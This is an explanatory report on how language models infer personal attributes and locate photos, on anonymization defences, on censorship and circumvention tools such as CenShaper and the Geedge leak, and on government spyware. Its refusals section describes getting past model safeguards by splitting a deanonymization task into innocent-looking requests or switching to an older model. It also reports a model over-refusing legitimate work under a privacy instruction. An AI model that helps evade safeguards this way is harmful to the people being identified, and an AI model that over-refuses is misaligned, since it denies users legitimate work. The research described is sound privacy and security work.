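An advertiser or a government may not need to know a writer's name, only whether the writer is young, poor or living in a certain city. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested whether language models could infer such attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. They labeled eight attributes by hand, including age, income, location and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95% of the time. The model cost about a hundredth as much as human labelers and was 240 times as fast.

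In one example, a commenter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual maneuver. A local reader could have made the same inference, but wouldn't do so for thousands of profiles.

A guess counted as right if it matched the researchers' labels, which were themselves inferences. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal attributes. A more recent system, AutoProfiler, in which four agents work together, extracted attributes with 85–92% accuracy in a 2025 study that Lermen and colleagues cite. The researchers in that study still had to search LinkedIn by hand to connect the attributes to names.

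A combination of attributes can still identify a person. Latanya Sweeney estimated that the combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth is unique for 87% of Americans. People also have trouble predicting what a model will infer. In Wang and Feamster's *Beyond PII* (2026), 240 Americans judged which snippets of text would reveal personal information and did only slightly better than chance.

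### Locating photographs

Models can also use the pictures that many posts include. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that in April 2025 social media users began giving OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models photographs of dimly lit bars and random street corners, and that the models often named the place correctly. People share their successes more readily than their failures, so we can't infer from this trend how often the models were right.

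In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models on four collections of images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images that resembled social media posts, which is a privacy concern because people publish such images. Agents may do better still. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes one that uses several tools in turn to narrow down a location.

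Deleting the location data that a phone stores in a picture file doesn't stop a model from working out where the photo was taken. The benchmark in *Where on Earth?* (2025) uses images without such data, so models have to rely on visible clues such as road markings, sign styles and vegetation. To hide the location, the owner would have to guess which details matter, as with text, and then crop them out or alter them.

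### Removing identifying details from text

The usual way to anonymize text is to run software that finds and masks names, addresses and phone numbers. This software handles obvious identifiers reasonably well but misses clues that depend on context. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out. Readers can calculate the writer's approximate age from that sentence, even though it contains no date of birth.

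Staab and colleagues set two models against each other. One tries to infer the writer's attributes and explains which words revealed them. The other rewrites those words, and the first tries again. After three rounds, the first model's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3%. Participants in a 50-person study consistently preferred the models' rewrites to the output of commercial tools, which can make text hard to read by replacing whole phrases with symbols. But an attacker who is still right 45% of the time can learn a good deal from a long history of posts.

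The method also depends on knowing what to hide. For *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated conversations and meeting transcripts containing personal details in realistic combinations. They counted a person as identified if a model could recover a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. When the text stated the details in standard form, the success rates were:

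- 100% with no anonymization
- 41% after masking with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool
- 26% after a single rewrite by GPT-4.1
- 2% after the repeated rewriting of Staab and colleagues, with a list of exactly which attributes to remove
- 56% after the same repeated rewriting with a generic list

When the text gave details in unusual forms, such as slang or odd formatting, the last two figures rose to 18% and 84%. Krčo and colleagues had only 100 profiles for each level of difficulty, but differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. A person hiding a specific fact can give the model a precise list only if they know which facts are revealing, and the participants in Wang and Feamster's study mostly didn't know.

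Wen and Li tested several defenses against agents that can search the web. They used 143 of their artificial interviews, choosing only those that at least one configuration had identified. The table shows the share that each attacker identified. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model from 2025, and Kimi K3 is one of the strongest they tested.

| Treatment of the text | GPT-4.1 Mini | Kimi K3 | Average of 12 configurations |
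|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar terms masked | 26.6% | 85.3% | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 18.9% | 65.0% | 45.9% |
| Passages that helped earlier attackers removed | 11.2% | 54.5% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 15.4% | 56.6% | 34.2% |

Wen and Li found that every treatment helped, but whichever treatment was used, the strong attacker identified more people from the treated texts than the weak attacker did from the originals. Masking left in ordinary phrases that describe a role, a project and a period of time. Adding false details didn't reliably prevent identification. Several agents detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, classified them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

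Replacing true details changed less than 1% of the characters, but it put false facts in the text, which may make the interview useless to a researcher who wants to learn from it. Whistleblowers face a similar problem, because the detail that identifies a nurse may be the name of the unsafe ward that the nurse wants to report.

### Disguising style

Rewriting can also hide the habits of style that let software link two texts with no facts in common, and language models tend to smooth these habits away. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when a model revised personal narratives, 13 markers of style shifted in consistent directions. The biggest changes were in vocabulary and in small words like "of" and "but", which authorship matching relies on. The writers lost some of their individual voice, which is a drawback in a personal essay but could help someone who wants to complain anonymously.

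One disguised post is fairly safe from this kind of matching, but a long series is not. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier Reddit experiment in which the right author was among the eight closest matches 2% of the time with one unaltered comment and 93% of the time with 16. Most rewriting tools treat each post separately, so any traces they leave in one post are likely to recur in the next.

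Ma and colleagues' tool generates several rewrites of each post and chooses among them by looking at the whole collection. It divides a writer's posts into two bundles and mainly minimizes

$$\alpha\,\cos(v,v')-(1-\alpha)\,\bar{c},$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the embeddings of the writer's two bundles, $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity to the most similar bundles by other people, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term makes the writer's bundles less alike, and the second makes them blend in with other people's.

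After the tool rewrote posts by 250 bloggers, with 16 posts in each bundle, the right author was still among the attacker's eight closest matches 61.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% and 94.0% for two earlier tools. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. The tool is a clear improvement, but it still leaves most of the bloggers exposed. It chooses its rewrites with the same kind of authorship model that the attacker uses to match them, which could make it look more effective than it is. However, it also did better than the earlier tools against an independent method that counts short sequences of characters.

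Ma and colleagues measured the loss of meaning only with automatic scores and a few examples. On Reddit posts, the rewrites scored about 73 out of 100 for preserving meaning, and their emotional tone matched the original in 83–85.5% of cases. The examples kept the main details, such as the name of a disease and the need for medical help. Of the two earlier tools, the one that hid authors better often lost the point of the post.

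Rewriting a text but keeping its events preserves much of what Lermen and colleagues' system uses, since it looks mainly at what people say. A writer who wants to avoid being matched by both style and content has to hide both consistently across an account. Simply asking a model to imitate another writer may not be enough, according to *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026).

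A writer who uses a company's chatbot to rewrite a sensitive draft reveals the draft to that company. A model on the writer's own computer avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that a small model can ruin a text by repeatedly rewriting it to defeat an attacker.

*Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) adds a computed string of text to the end of a post to make the attacker's model refuse to infer anything or guess wrongly. This approach is closer to the adversarial perturbations used on photographs. Computing the string requires access to a model's inner workings, so for closed models the method rewrites the post instead. An attacker who notices the string can delete it or switch to another model.

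### Refusals and rate limits

Companies can train language models to refuse to identify people, and some models do refuse. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often wouldn't guess a person's attributes, so they used the older GPT-4.1 for their attack, and a real attacker could do the same. An attacker can also split the job into parts. Summarizing a profile, searching for similar ones and ranking the results all look like ordinary requests, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could tell the difference. In earlier work on the scientists' interviews, Li got past the models' safeguards this way and identified six of 24 people.

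Wen and Li tested an instruction, given at the start of the conversation, not to identify anyone. It lowered the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. Two configurations stopped naming people altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people than without the instruction. When the models withheld the name, they still described the person in detail 58% of the time, and in 37% of cases the name had already turned up in their searches, where anyone with access to the search record could read it.

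An attacker would leave out a privacy instruction, so its main use is to prevent accidental identification. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked harmless questions, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. A privacy instruction reduced these rates to 7% and zero, with a small loss of usefulness. When the user asked about a specific person, the instruction also almost completely stopped Claude 4.5 from linking the records, but the model's score for completing the task fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Ko and colleagues attribute this drop to the model refusing too much, including legitimate comparisons of the two tables.

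A model asked where a photograph was taken could give a less precise answer instead of refusing, such as the country but not the street. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) includes follow-up questions in its tests, because a user who gets a vague answer can ask for a more specific one.

None of these measures restricts someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's main test used open-weight models, so an attacker loses little performance by using one.

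A website can rate-limit each visitor's profile downloads, detect automated copying and refuse bulk exports. These measures make it harder to collect a whole site's worth of candidates, which the larger system needs. They give less protection to someone an attacker has already singled out, since reading one person's posts takes few requests. They also can't protect posts that other people have already copied. Lermen and colleagues, for example, took some of their Reddit data from an archive of comments that anyone could download.

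## Measurements of internet censorship and the tools that get around it

Unlike a pseudonymous writer, someone who tries to open a blocked website soon learns whether the censor detected the connection. Researchers can test this too by sending traffic through a censor's network, so there is better evidence about deployed censorship systems than about most other kinds of surveillance.

### What a censor sees in encrypted traffic

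Most websites encrypt their traffic with a standard called TLS. The browser and the server first exchange a few messages, known as the handshake, to agree on keys. After that, nobody in between can read the contents. But a censor can still see the server's numerical address and usually the website's name, which the browser sends in plain text in its first message. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026), a study of how to disguise proxy traffic, found the name in 99.8% of connections that used the newest version of TLS.

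A proxy hides the website's name and address, but not the size, direction and timing of the packets. A browser typically sends a short request and gets back a burst of large packets. In the data Hussain and colleagues used to train their model, the median delay before a reply was 5.3 milliseconds, while consecutive packets from the same sender were 0.03 milliseconds apart. TLS divides the data into encrypted blocks, and the censor can see their lengths too.

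### From lists of addresses to random-looking data

The simplest way to censor the internet is to block a list of forbidden sites. China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, does this in several ways, according to *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026). It blocks IP addresses, filters connections by the site name in the first TLS message, inspects unencrypted web requests, and sends false answers to devices that look up a site's address.

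A blocklist works only against servers the censor knows about, and blocking an address can cut off unrelated services that share it. In 2018 Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram, which kept moving to new addresses at large cloud companies. The state censorship agency, Roskomnadzor, blacklisted millions of addresses belonging to companies such as Amazon before giving up, according to the Russian news outlet Mediazona's *Behind the curtain. A comprehensive guide to Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026).

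A censor can look for unlisted proxies by analyzing traffic or by connecting to a suspicious server to see how it responds. Developers reacted with tools such as ScrambleSuit and obfs4, which encrypt the whole connection from the start so that it looks like random data. These tools also randomize packet sizes and timing differently for each server, so a censor can't use one server's pattern to find the others.

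Fully encrypted traffic looks random, while most ordinary connections begin with some readable structure. In early November 2021 the Great Firewall began to detect and block fully encrypted traffic in real time, just by observing it. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) measured this blocking in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* and found that it affected many popular protocols, including Shadowsocks, VMess and obfs4. The firewall didn't need a separate description of each protocol because they all look random.

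### One handshake inside another

Another approach is to imitate an application the censor is unwilling to block. SkypeMorph, for example, copied the packet sizes and timing of Skype video calls. Researchers have warned since 2013 that it is hard to imitate an application convincingly without running it. Some later tools run the actual application. Protozoa replaces the video data in a real call with the user's traffic, but this requires keeping a call going and is hard to add to an existing proxy.

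Many proxies now use TLS so that a connection to them looks like a visit to an ordinary website. The website the user visits through the proxy probably uses TLS too, so a second handshake takes place inside the encrypted connection. A censor can't read this inner handshake but may still recognize it, because its messages have typical sizes and go back and forth in a typical order. Random padding changes the sizes but not the order.

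Xue and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is enough to detect such proxies. Their method removes the outer handshake and tests whether the remaining packets still look like the start of a TLS connection. An ordinary visit has only one handshake, so its remaining packets usually don't.

Timing can also reveal a proxy. A proxy acknowledges the user's packets at once but has to wait for the distant website before it can pass on a reply. The gap between the acknowledgment and the reply is therefore longer than for an ordinary server. The random delays that obfs4's developers added as a disguise can make this gap more noticeable.

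These were researchers' demonstrations. China and Russia have both blocked many kinds of proxy. Reports from users and developers suggested that they did so by analyzing traffic patterns, but outsiders could only infer the method. In 2025 a leak let outsiders examine a censor's software directly.

### Code and claims in the Geedge leak

On September 11, 2025, the group Enlace Hacktivista published about 600 GB of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* calls it the largest leak of internal documents in the Great Firewall's history. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, and many of its engineers came from MESA Lab.

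Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, telecom operators can install this device to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. InterSecLab, a research group that analyzed the leaked documents, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it couldn't identify. Geedge was also developing similar systems for Xinjiang and other Chinese regions. The Jamestown Foundation reports that additional software modules let security agencies look up VPN users and use the results to write new blocking or monitoring rules.

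The source code is better evidence of what the product can do than the company's descriptions. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built the gateway's software from this code and ran it on their own machines. This showed them which protocols it can read and how its blocking rules are written. They also found quirks, such as custom random number generators, that let outsiders recognize the software from its behavior on a network. They used these quirks to identify similar systems in the Great Firewall.

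Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* reports that Geedge's code matched only one of the three known systems the Great Firewall uses to send false answers to address lookups. We therefore can't infer how the whole firewall works from Geedge's code.

Two of the three *CenShaper* researchers also worked on the code analysis. *CenShaper* reports that the leaked code uses packet sizes and directions to identify circumvention tools. Censors therefore have software for the kind of analysis that researchers had demonstrated, though the code alone can't show how often an operator uses it or how many ordinary connections it blocks by mistake. Risky Bulletin quotes the code analysis as saying that the software's developers copied code from several other parties, and that updating one database of app signatures caused a core component to restart.

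Much of Geedge's work on individual apps seems to have involved fairly simple rules. Lantern (2026), which makes a circumvention tool, used language models to extract technical details from the leak. One memo describes a largely manual process in which staff download an app, record its traffic and pick out identifying details such as server names. A rule against Lantern's tool, dated November 2024, is a list of 1,604 server addresses. Lantern describes another rule that flags anyone who contacts at least 30 servers within five seconds, if the connections are short, use high port numbers and belong to no recognized protocol.

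These findings need checking. Lantern warns that a support ticket or a line in a programmer's log isn't a verified fact, and it gives the five-second rule only medium confidence. Still, none of these rules requires machine learning.

Geedge's claims of success are also weak evidence on their own. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) describes a list of nine commercial VPNs that Geedge had marked as "resolved", with methods for identifying and filtering their traffic. Geedge had also built a tool to find the servers used by Psiphon, a free VPN, so that operators could block them. In Myanmar, volunteer tests collected by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) show that access to Psiphon was highly limited from June 2024 to March 2025. But an analyst at Psiphon told the newspaper that the service gained users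 during the worst of the disruption, because the blocking affected other tools at least as much.

In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues tested the leaked files against live networks on a larger scale, extracting 6.9 million website domains and checking whether they were blocked in China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria. China blocked 218,339 of them (3.2%) and Myanmar 3,131. A domain's presence in the files is therefore poor evidence that anyone blocks it, and the researchers stress that actual blocklists are rare in the leak. However, some files did correspond closely to censorship. A list of NordVPN's servers contained 4,810 blocked domains. Of all the blocked domains they found, 93.7% were missing from the two lists most widely used in censorship research.

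### A different disguise for each proxy

Hussain and colleagues designed CenShaper, released in November 2026, to counter the analysis of traffic patterns. To learn what ordinary traffic looks like, they first recorded the sizes, directions and timing of packets, but not their contents, in about 12 million TLS connections at a regional American internet provider that serves a million people. They analyzed the first 20 data packets after each handshake.

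They described each connection as a list of numbers and compared servers with the measure

$$H=\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|}{2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|},$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are random connections to one server, $Y$ and $Y'$ are random connections to another, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If the two servers' traffic follows the same pattern, $H$ is 0, and it can't exceed 1. For two randomly chosen servers, the median was 29%. For servers of the same service at different addresses, it was 0.36%.

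These differences are a problem for proxies that imitate web traffic in general, as the earlier tool ProxyShaper did, because few real servers resemble the average of all servers. With a single connection, a simple test could tell a typical server's traffic from the general mixture 90% of the time, and with ten connections it was right more than 95% of the time for nearly every server. Proxies that all copy the same average might also share a flaw, so a censor that found one proxy could use it to find the others.

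Hussain and colleagues therefore have each proxy imitate a different real server. They first train a model on 8,000 connections to many servers to learn general patterns, such as the longer delay before a reply. They then adapt it to the chosen server with 160 recorded connections. In their data, servers' patterns changed very little over three days, so a recording stays useful for at least that long.

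For every new connection, the model generates a schedule that sets the size, direction and delay of the first 20 data packets. The user's software and the proxy pad, split and delay the real data to fit it. Both ends need the same schedule, but exchanging messages to agree on one could reveal the proxy, so each end generates it from a secret that they already share after the TLS handshake. The model consists of decision trees that use whole-number counts because a neural network can give slightly different results on different machines, and the two schedules would then disagree.

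In a test of CenShaper, an automated browser visited 2,000 popular websites through five kinds of proxy. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attack based on the inner handshake detected 85.6–89.7% of the connections without CenShaper, depending on the proxy, and about 3% with it. At a false positive rate of 5%, CenShaper reduced detection from over 97% to less than 17%.

The researchers also trained a classifier on CenShaper's own traffic. The table compares the results at a false positive rate of 1%.

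| What the censor trained its detector on | Disguised connections detected |
|---|---|
| Proxies without CenShaper (inner-handshake attack) | 3% |
| CenShaper proxies that imitate other services | 8.2% |
| CenShaper proxies that imitate the same service at other addresses | 42% |
| CenShaper proxies that imitate every server in the test | 77% |

The 3% figure applies to a censor that hasn't yet adapted to CenShaper, and the 77% figure to one that has examples of every disguise. As with altered photographs, the protection is much weaker against an opponent that can train on examples of it.

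A censor would have trouble getting all those examples from the proxies, because if it had found every proxy, it could block their addresses. But it might obtain the list of imitated servers, which Hussain and colleagues say providers must keep as secret as the proxies' addresses. It could also guess which servers are imitated. The software has to reach ordinary users, so a censor can get a copy, record popular servers on its own network and generate disguised traffic to train on. Hussain and colleagues recommend imitating services that are too important for the censor to block, and mention Russia's explicit list of sites that stay available during shutdowns. If providers chose from a short list like that, detection might be closer to 42% than to 8%.

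Even with a detection rate of 77% and a false positive rate of 1%, a censor that blocked single connections would block many ordinary ones for each proxy connection it caught, because proxies are so rare. It could instead count how often its classifier flags each server, as in the method described earlier for obfs4. With the same formula and a one-in-a-million chance of error, it would need about 50 connections per server at a detection rate of 77%, but about 5,600 at 8.2%. The figure of 50 is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the classifier flags all ordinary servers equally often. It would probably flag the real servers that the proxies imitate much more often than others. Hussain and colleagues tested only single connections.

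These tests also did not involve a real censor. The recordings come from one American network, and the researchers left out active probing and any analysis of later packets. In the classifier test, they measured delays as the packets left CenShaper, to separate its effects from those of their test network. A censor would see the traffic after it had crossed part of the internet. The proxy took 8.9 milliseconds to answer the first handshake message with CenShaper and 1.7 without it. A censor could look for that difference, although the researchers suggest a way to remove it.

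The proxy's address is harder to disguise than its traffic. A censor that has mapped the traffic patterns and addresses of popular services could notice a connection that looks like a visit to Netflix but goes to an address Netflix doesn't use. Hussain and colleagues reply that the censor would have to update such a map constantly, while a provider can easily switch a proxy to another disguise.

### Russia: boxes in the network, checks on the phone

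Russia passed a law in 2019 that requires every internet provider to install filtering devices. The agency Roskomnadzor controls these devices, which use deep packet inspection and can slow or block a connection. Mediazona reports that in late 2025 the agency disrupted VLESS, one of the more advanced proxy protocols, but that most VPN providers gave their users new settings in response.

Mediazona thinks pressure on companies has been more effective. Apple has repeatedly removed VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's demand, and disguising traffic doesn't help people who can't install the app. A project that tracks such removals counted 761 unavailable apps in the category that includes VPNs, though some may not be VPNs.

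Russia has also planned to spend 2.27 billion rubles on filtering with machine learning. Separately, Mediazona cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant that the government wants to spend about $186 million to expand the filtering system. By 2030 the devices would handle 954 terabits per second, 2.5 times as much as in early 2026. A telecoms source told Kommersant that the current devices sometimes can't handle all the traffic, so blocked sites occasionally become accessible. The spending plans don't show that the filters already use AI or that AI finds VPNs more reliably than simpler rules. Showing either would take tests on live connections, like those that Wu and colleagues ran on the Great Firewall.

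In March 2026 Russia's digital development minister told more than 20 internet companies to shut out VPN users by April 15, according to Russian press reports that Mediazona summarizes. With this order, the government turned to a method that doesn't involve classifying traffic. The companies included the technology company Yandex, the bank Sberbank and several online marketplaces. Those that refused risked losing their official accreditation as IT firms and their place on the list of services that work during shutdowns.

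The ministry's manual for these companies describes three stages of checks. A company first compares the user's address with lists of Russian and blacklisted addresses. Its app then contacts one Russian and one foreign domain at the same time and compares the responses, which can reveal a VPN that carries only foreign traffic. The third stage extends the checks to desktop computers.

Traffic shaping doesn't prevent apps and online services from detecting a VPN. CenShaper changes how a connection looks between the phone and the proxy, but a bank's app runs on the phone, and the bank can see the address the request comes from. The state-backed messenger Max already used similar methods. A technical analysis published in March found that its Android version looked up the user's real address, tested whether services such as Telegram were reachable, and reported whether a VPN was active. Max's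 press service denied this and said the app needed the address for voice calls. Mediazona points out that the technology behind those calls doesn't require such a lookup.

Mediazona, writing a week before the deadline, expected the checks to have limited effect. Apps on iPhones can't easily detect whether a VPN is on. VPN developers can identify the domains used for the test and make exceptions for them. Android users can exclude particular apps from the VPN, but they have to know which ones.

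The checks also produce false positives because many people use a VPN to work remotely. The manual's proposals for reducing these errors involve collecting more information about people who have done nothing forbidden. It proposes a list of approved company VPNs and tells companies to monitor whether people use them during working hours. In unclear cases, it tells companies to compare the user's address with GPS and mobile base-station data.

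During mobile internet shutdowns in Russia, only approved services work, so the government doesn't need to detect VPNs. The approved list began with 57 websites in September 2025 and has grown since. Imitating the packet sizes of an approved site doesn't help if the phone can't reach the proxy's address. This kind of blocking also seriously disrupts life for people who aren't trying to evade censorship. Mobile internet was out in central Moscow for nearly three weeks in March 2026, and in regions with frequent shutdowns people have been unable to order taxis or pay by card.

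### How many people get through

A tool can defeat a censor's classifier and still reach few people. Earlier estimates of VPN use in China ranged from 3% to 30% of internet users. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) used the Geedge leak to narrow that range. The leaked files include weekly reports from January to July 2023 on internet traffic at two of Xinjiang's three main providers.

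The reports don't count VPN users, so Batke and Edelson estimated upper and lower limits for the share of people in the region who use VPNs. Their upper limit is just over 4%, the average share of foreign traffic in all traffic that crossed the region's borders. For the lower limit, they used Google, the foreign service with the most users in the reports. About 48,000 addresses contacted it on an average day. They doubled this to allow for missing data and rounded it up to 100,000 people, or 0.4% of the region's population. They conclude that the share of people using VPNs is in the low single digits.

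Neither limit is strict. The upper limit is a share of traffic, so more than 4% of people could use a VPN if each used it only a little. The lower limit includes many connections to Google that probably failed, since they averaged only 1.7 MB per user, less than a single search requires. But it leaves out people who use a VPN only occasionally, and unauthorized VPNs would have hidden their users' destinations from Geedge.

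Xinjiang is the most heavily surveilled region of China, and people there have been severely punished just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson accept that VPN use is probably higher elsewhere, but argue that even two or three times the Xinjiang rate would still be in the single digits. The data are from 2023, so they don't reflect newer tools or blocking.

Low use doesn't necessarily mean the tools fail technically. Some people are afraid to use them, can't find one or are satisfied with Chinese apps. Others pay for "airports", the underground proxy services that *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* describes. Disguising traffic better does little to reduce fear or make a tool easier to find. CenShaper's users, for example, would still need to get the software and a proxy's address through a channel that the censor hasn't blocked.

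Some evidence suggests that more people would use foreign services if they could. WhatsApp use on one Xinjiang provider suddenly increased in late May and early June 2023. Within a few weeks, the number of users had grown by several orders of magnitude, even though people in the region knew how dangerous having the app could be. Batke and Edelson suspect that a new circumvention tool worked briefly or that a technical change let the traffic through.

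## Investigators' reports on phone spyware and AI-built monitoring tools

Someone whose phone carries spyware usually notices nothing, because whoever installed it is trying to hide it. This differs from censorship, where a user whose VPN stops working can guess that a censor has blocked it. With spyware, the watcher is the one evading detection, and investigators try to detect the watcher.

Spyware reads messages on the phone itself, so encrypting them in transit doesn't stop it. In a "zero-click" attack, the spyware infects the phone without the owner opening or tapping anything. John Scott-Railton is a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates such attacks. He says in European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026) that ordinary users can't reliably tell whether their phones are infected.

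### Tracing Graphite from a server to the phones

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, sells spyware called Graphite to governments. Graphite reportedly gives access to a phone's messaging apps rather than the whole device. A senior executive told Forbes in 2021 that the company would never sell to authoritarian governments.

The investigation in Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (March 2025) began with a tip about a single internet domain. Its server returned unusual certificates, the files a server uses to identify itself. The researchers searched records from an internet scanning service for the same peculiarities and found 150 related certificates. Two of the servers had also used a second type of certificate, which led to more servers on the lines of local telecom companies. The researchers suspect that some of these belong to Paragon's customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus,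 Denmark, Israel and Singapore. Some servers in Israel displayed a page titled "Paragon", and one old certificate contained the name of Paragon's spyware, "Graphite". Citizen Lab calls this evidence strong but circumstantial.

Citizen Lab gave its findings to Meta, which owns WhatsApp. WhatsApp then discovered and blocked a zero-click attack by Paragon, and on January 31, 2025, it warned roughly 90 users that they were probably targets. Three of them, all in Italy, let Citizen Lab examine their Android phones. One was the news editor Francesco Cancellato, and the others were Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who founded a group that rescues migrants at sea.

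The researchers looked for a trace that they believe only Graphite leaves. They found it on Caccia's phone for seven dates between December 22 and January 31, and on Casarini's for one. They didn't find it on Cancellato's, but this doesn't rule out an infection, because Android records such traces only sporadically and may overwrite them.

Graphite loads itself into legitimate apps, which leaves less for someone examining the phone to find. But the makers of those apps collect crash reports and other diagnostic data, so more companies have a chance to notice the spyware. Citizen Lab says most of these cases would have stayed hidden if WhatsApp and Apple hadn't warned the targets.

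The Italian government first denied knowing about the affair. Six days later it confirmed that it was a Paragon customer but denied that its intelligence services had spied on the known targets. It then told parliament that any information it hadn't yet disclosed was classified. Paragon told Citizen Lab that the lab's summary of the findings contained inaccuracies but didn't specify any.

### Patches and new methods

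WhatsApp's fix closed only one way into phones. On April 29, 2025, Apple warned another group of iPhone users about spyware. In *Paragon Spyware Used to Spy on European Journalists*, Schneier quotes Citizen Lab's finding that the same Paragon customer had targeted two of them with Graphite: the Italian journalist Ciro Pellegrino and a prominent European journalist who remained anonymous. Apple confirmed that it had blocked this zero-click attack too. Citizen Lab later described Francesco Nicodemo, an Italian political adviser, as the fifth confirmed target in Italy.

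These dates don't show that Paragon developed the iPhone attack to replace the one it had lost. Someone had already tried to infect the iPhone of David Yambio, a close associate of Casarini and Caccia, in June 2024. Citizen Lab couldn't establish whose spyware it was. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18. Spyware companies may use several methods at once, and investigators discover them in whatever order the traces turn up. Each fix is still expensive for the attacker, since Apple says such attacks cost millions of dollars to develop.

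Evidence of adaptation is clearer in Serbia, where a student-led protest movement began in November 2024. EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026), written by the digital rights group SHARE Foundation, reports that 12 people asked the group for help in August 2026 after Apple had warned them. SHARE also found a new version of the NoviSpy spyware on two other phones. Installing it requires physical access to the phone, and police had confiscated one of the two phones when they questioned its owner.

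Investigators first exposed NoviSpy in 2024, when it was sending stolen data to an address belonging to Serbia's Security Information Agency. The head of Amnesty International's Security Lab said the developers of the 2026 version specifically tried to avoid detection by security experts.

One of the 12 people Apple had warned was a member of the student movement. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that this person's iPhone was infected through iMessage in December 2025 or January 2026. The spyware was Pegasus, which is made by the Israeli company NSO Group and can read everything on a phone and turn on its microphone and camera. SHARE advises assuming that the other 11 phones were also infected.

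It isn't clear when Apple fixed the flaw. Citizen Lab believes the fix was in place "as of iOS 18.4.1", which Apple released in April 2025. If that version is right, the student's phone was running software at least eight months out of date. But Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab told ThePrint that Apple's updates have neutralized the spyware since the infection, which suggests a later fix.

It is also hard to prove who ordered a Pegasus attack. Scott-Railton says the most reliable evidence is in the logs the software keeps on the customer's premises. An investigator outside the government can't get these logs without its cooperation.

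In October 2026, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) added the rector of the University of Belgrade to the confirmed Pegasus victims. That month investigators also exposed a different way of delivering spyware, through online ads. When a web page or app loads, advertisers bid in an automatic auction to show that user an ad. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* describes how Discover-Tech, an Israeli company, used these auctions to profile millions of people and infect selected ones through the ads. *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the ads infected the devices of at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists with spyware from Candiru, another Israeli company. The ads also appeared on the internal networks of dozens of government agencies and international organizations, but the number of infected officials is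 unknown.

The usual advice not to open suspicious links doesn't protect people from such ads, but it apparently did protect a Serbian journalist who received a Pegasus link on the messaging app Viber in February 2025. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reports that she didn't click it and that a forensic analysis found no sign of Pegasus on her phone. For people at high risk, Citizen Lab recommends installing updates and turning on Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that greatly strengthens an iPhone's security.

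### Why the confirmed cases are a minimum

Scott-Railton compares spyware warnings to ants in a kitchen, because seeing one means many more are hiding. Investigators learned of most cases described here because a company noticed the attack and warned the target, who then asked for help. An attack that no company notices may never be found, some targets choose not to come forward, and a phone may no longer hold traces by the time someone examines it. Citizen Lab thinks the roughly 90 people WhatsApp warned are only a fraction of Graphite's targets, and its scans missed Italy, an admitted customer.

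The confirmed cases prove that governments' spyware has reached the phones of journalists and activists. We can't estimate the total number of attacks from these cases, because nobody knows what share investigators find. The cases are also unrepresentative, so we can't tell what proportion of all spyware use targets journalists and activists. A journalist who gets a warning may call Citizen Lab, but a drug trafficker whose phone police have infected with a judge's permission probably won't. Canada's national police disclosed that they had used spyware in 32 investigations between 2017 and 2022.

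### AI and the search for software flaws

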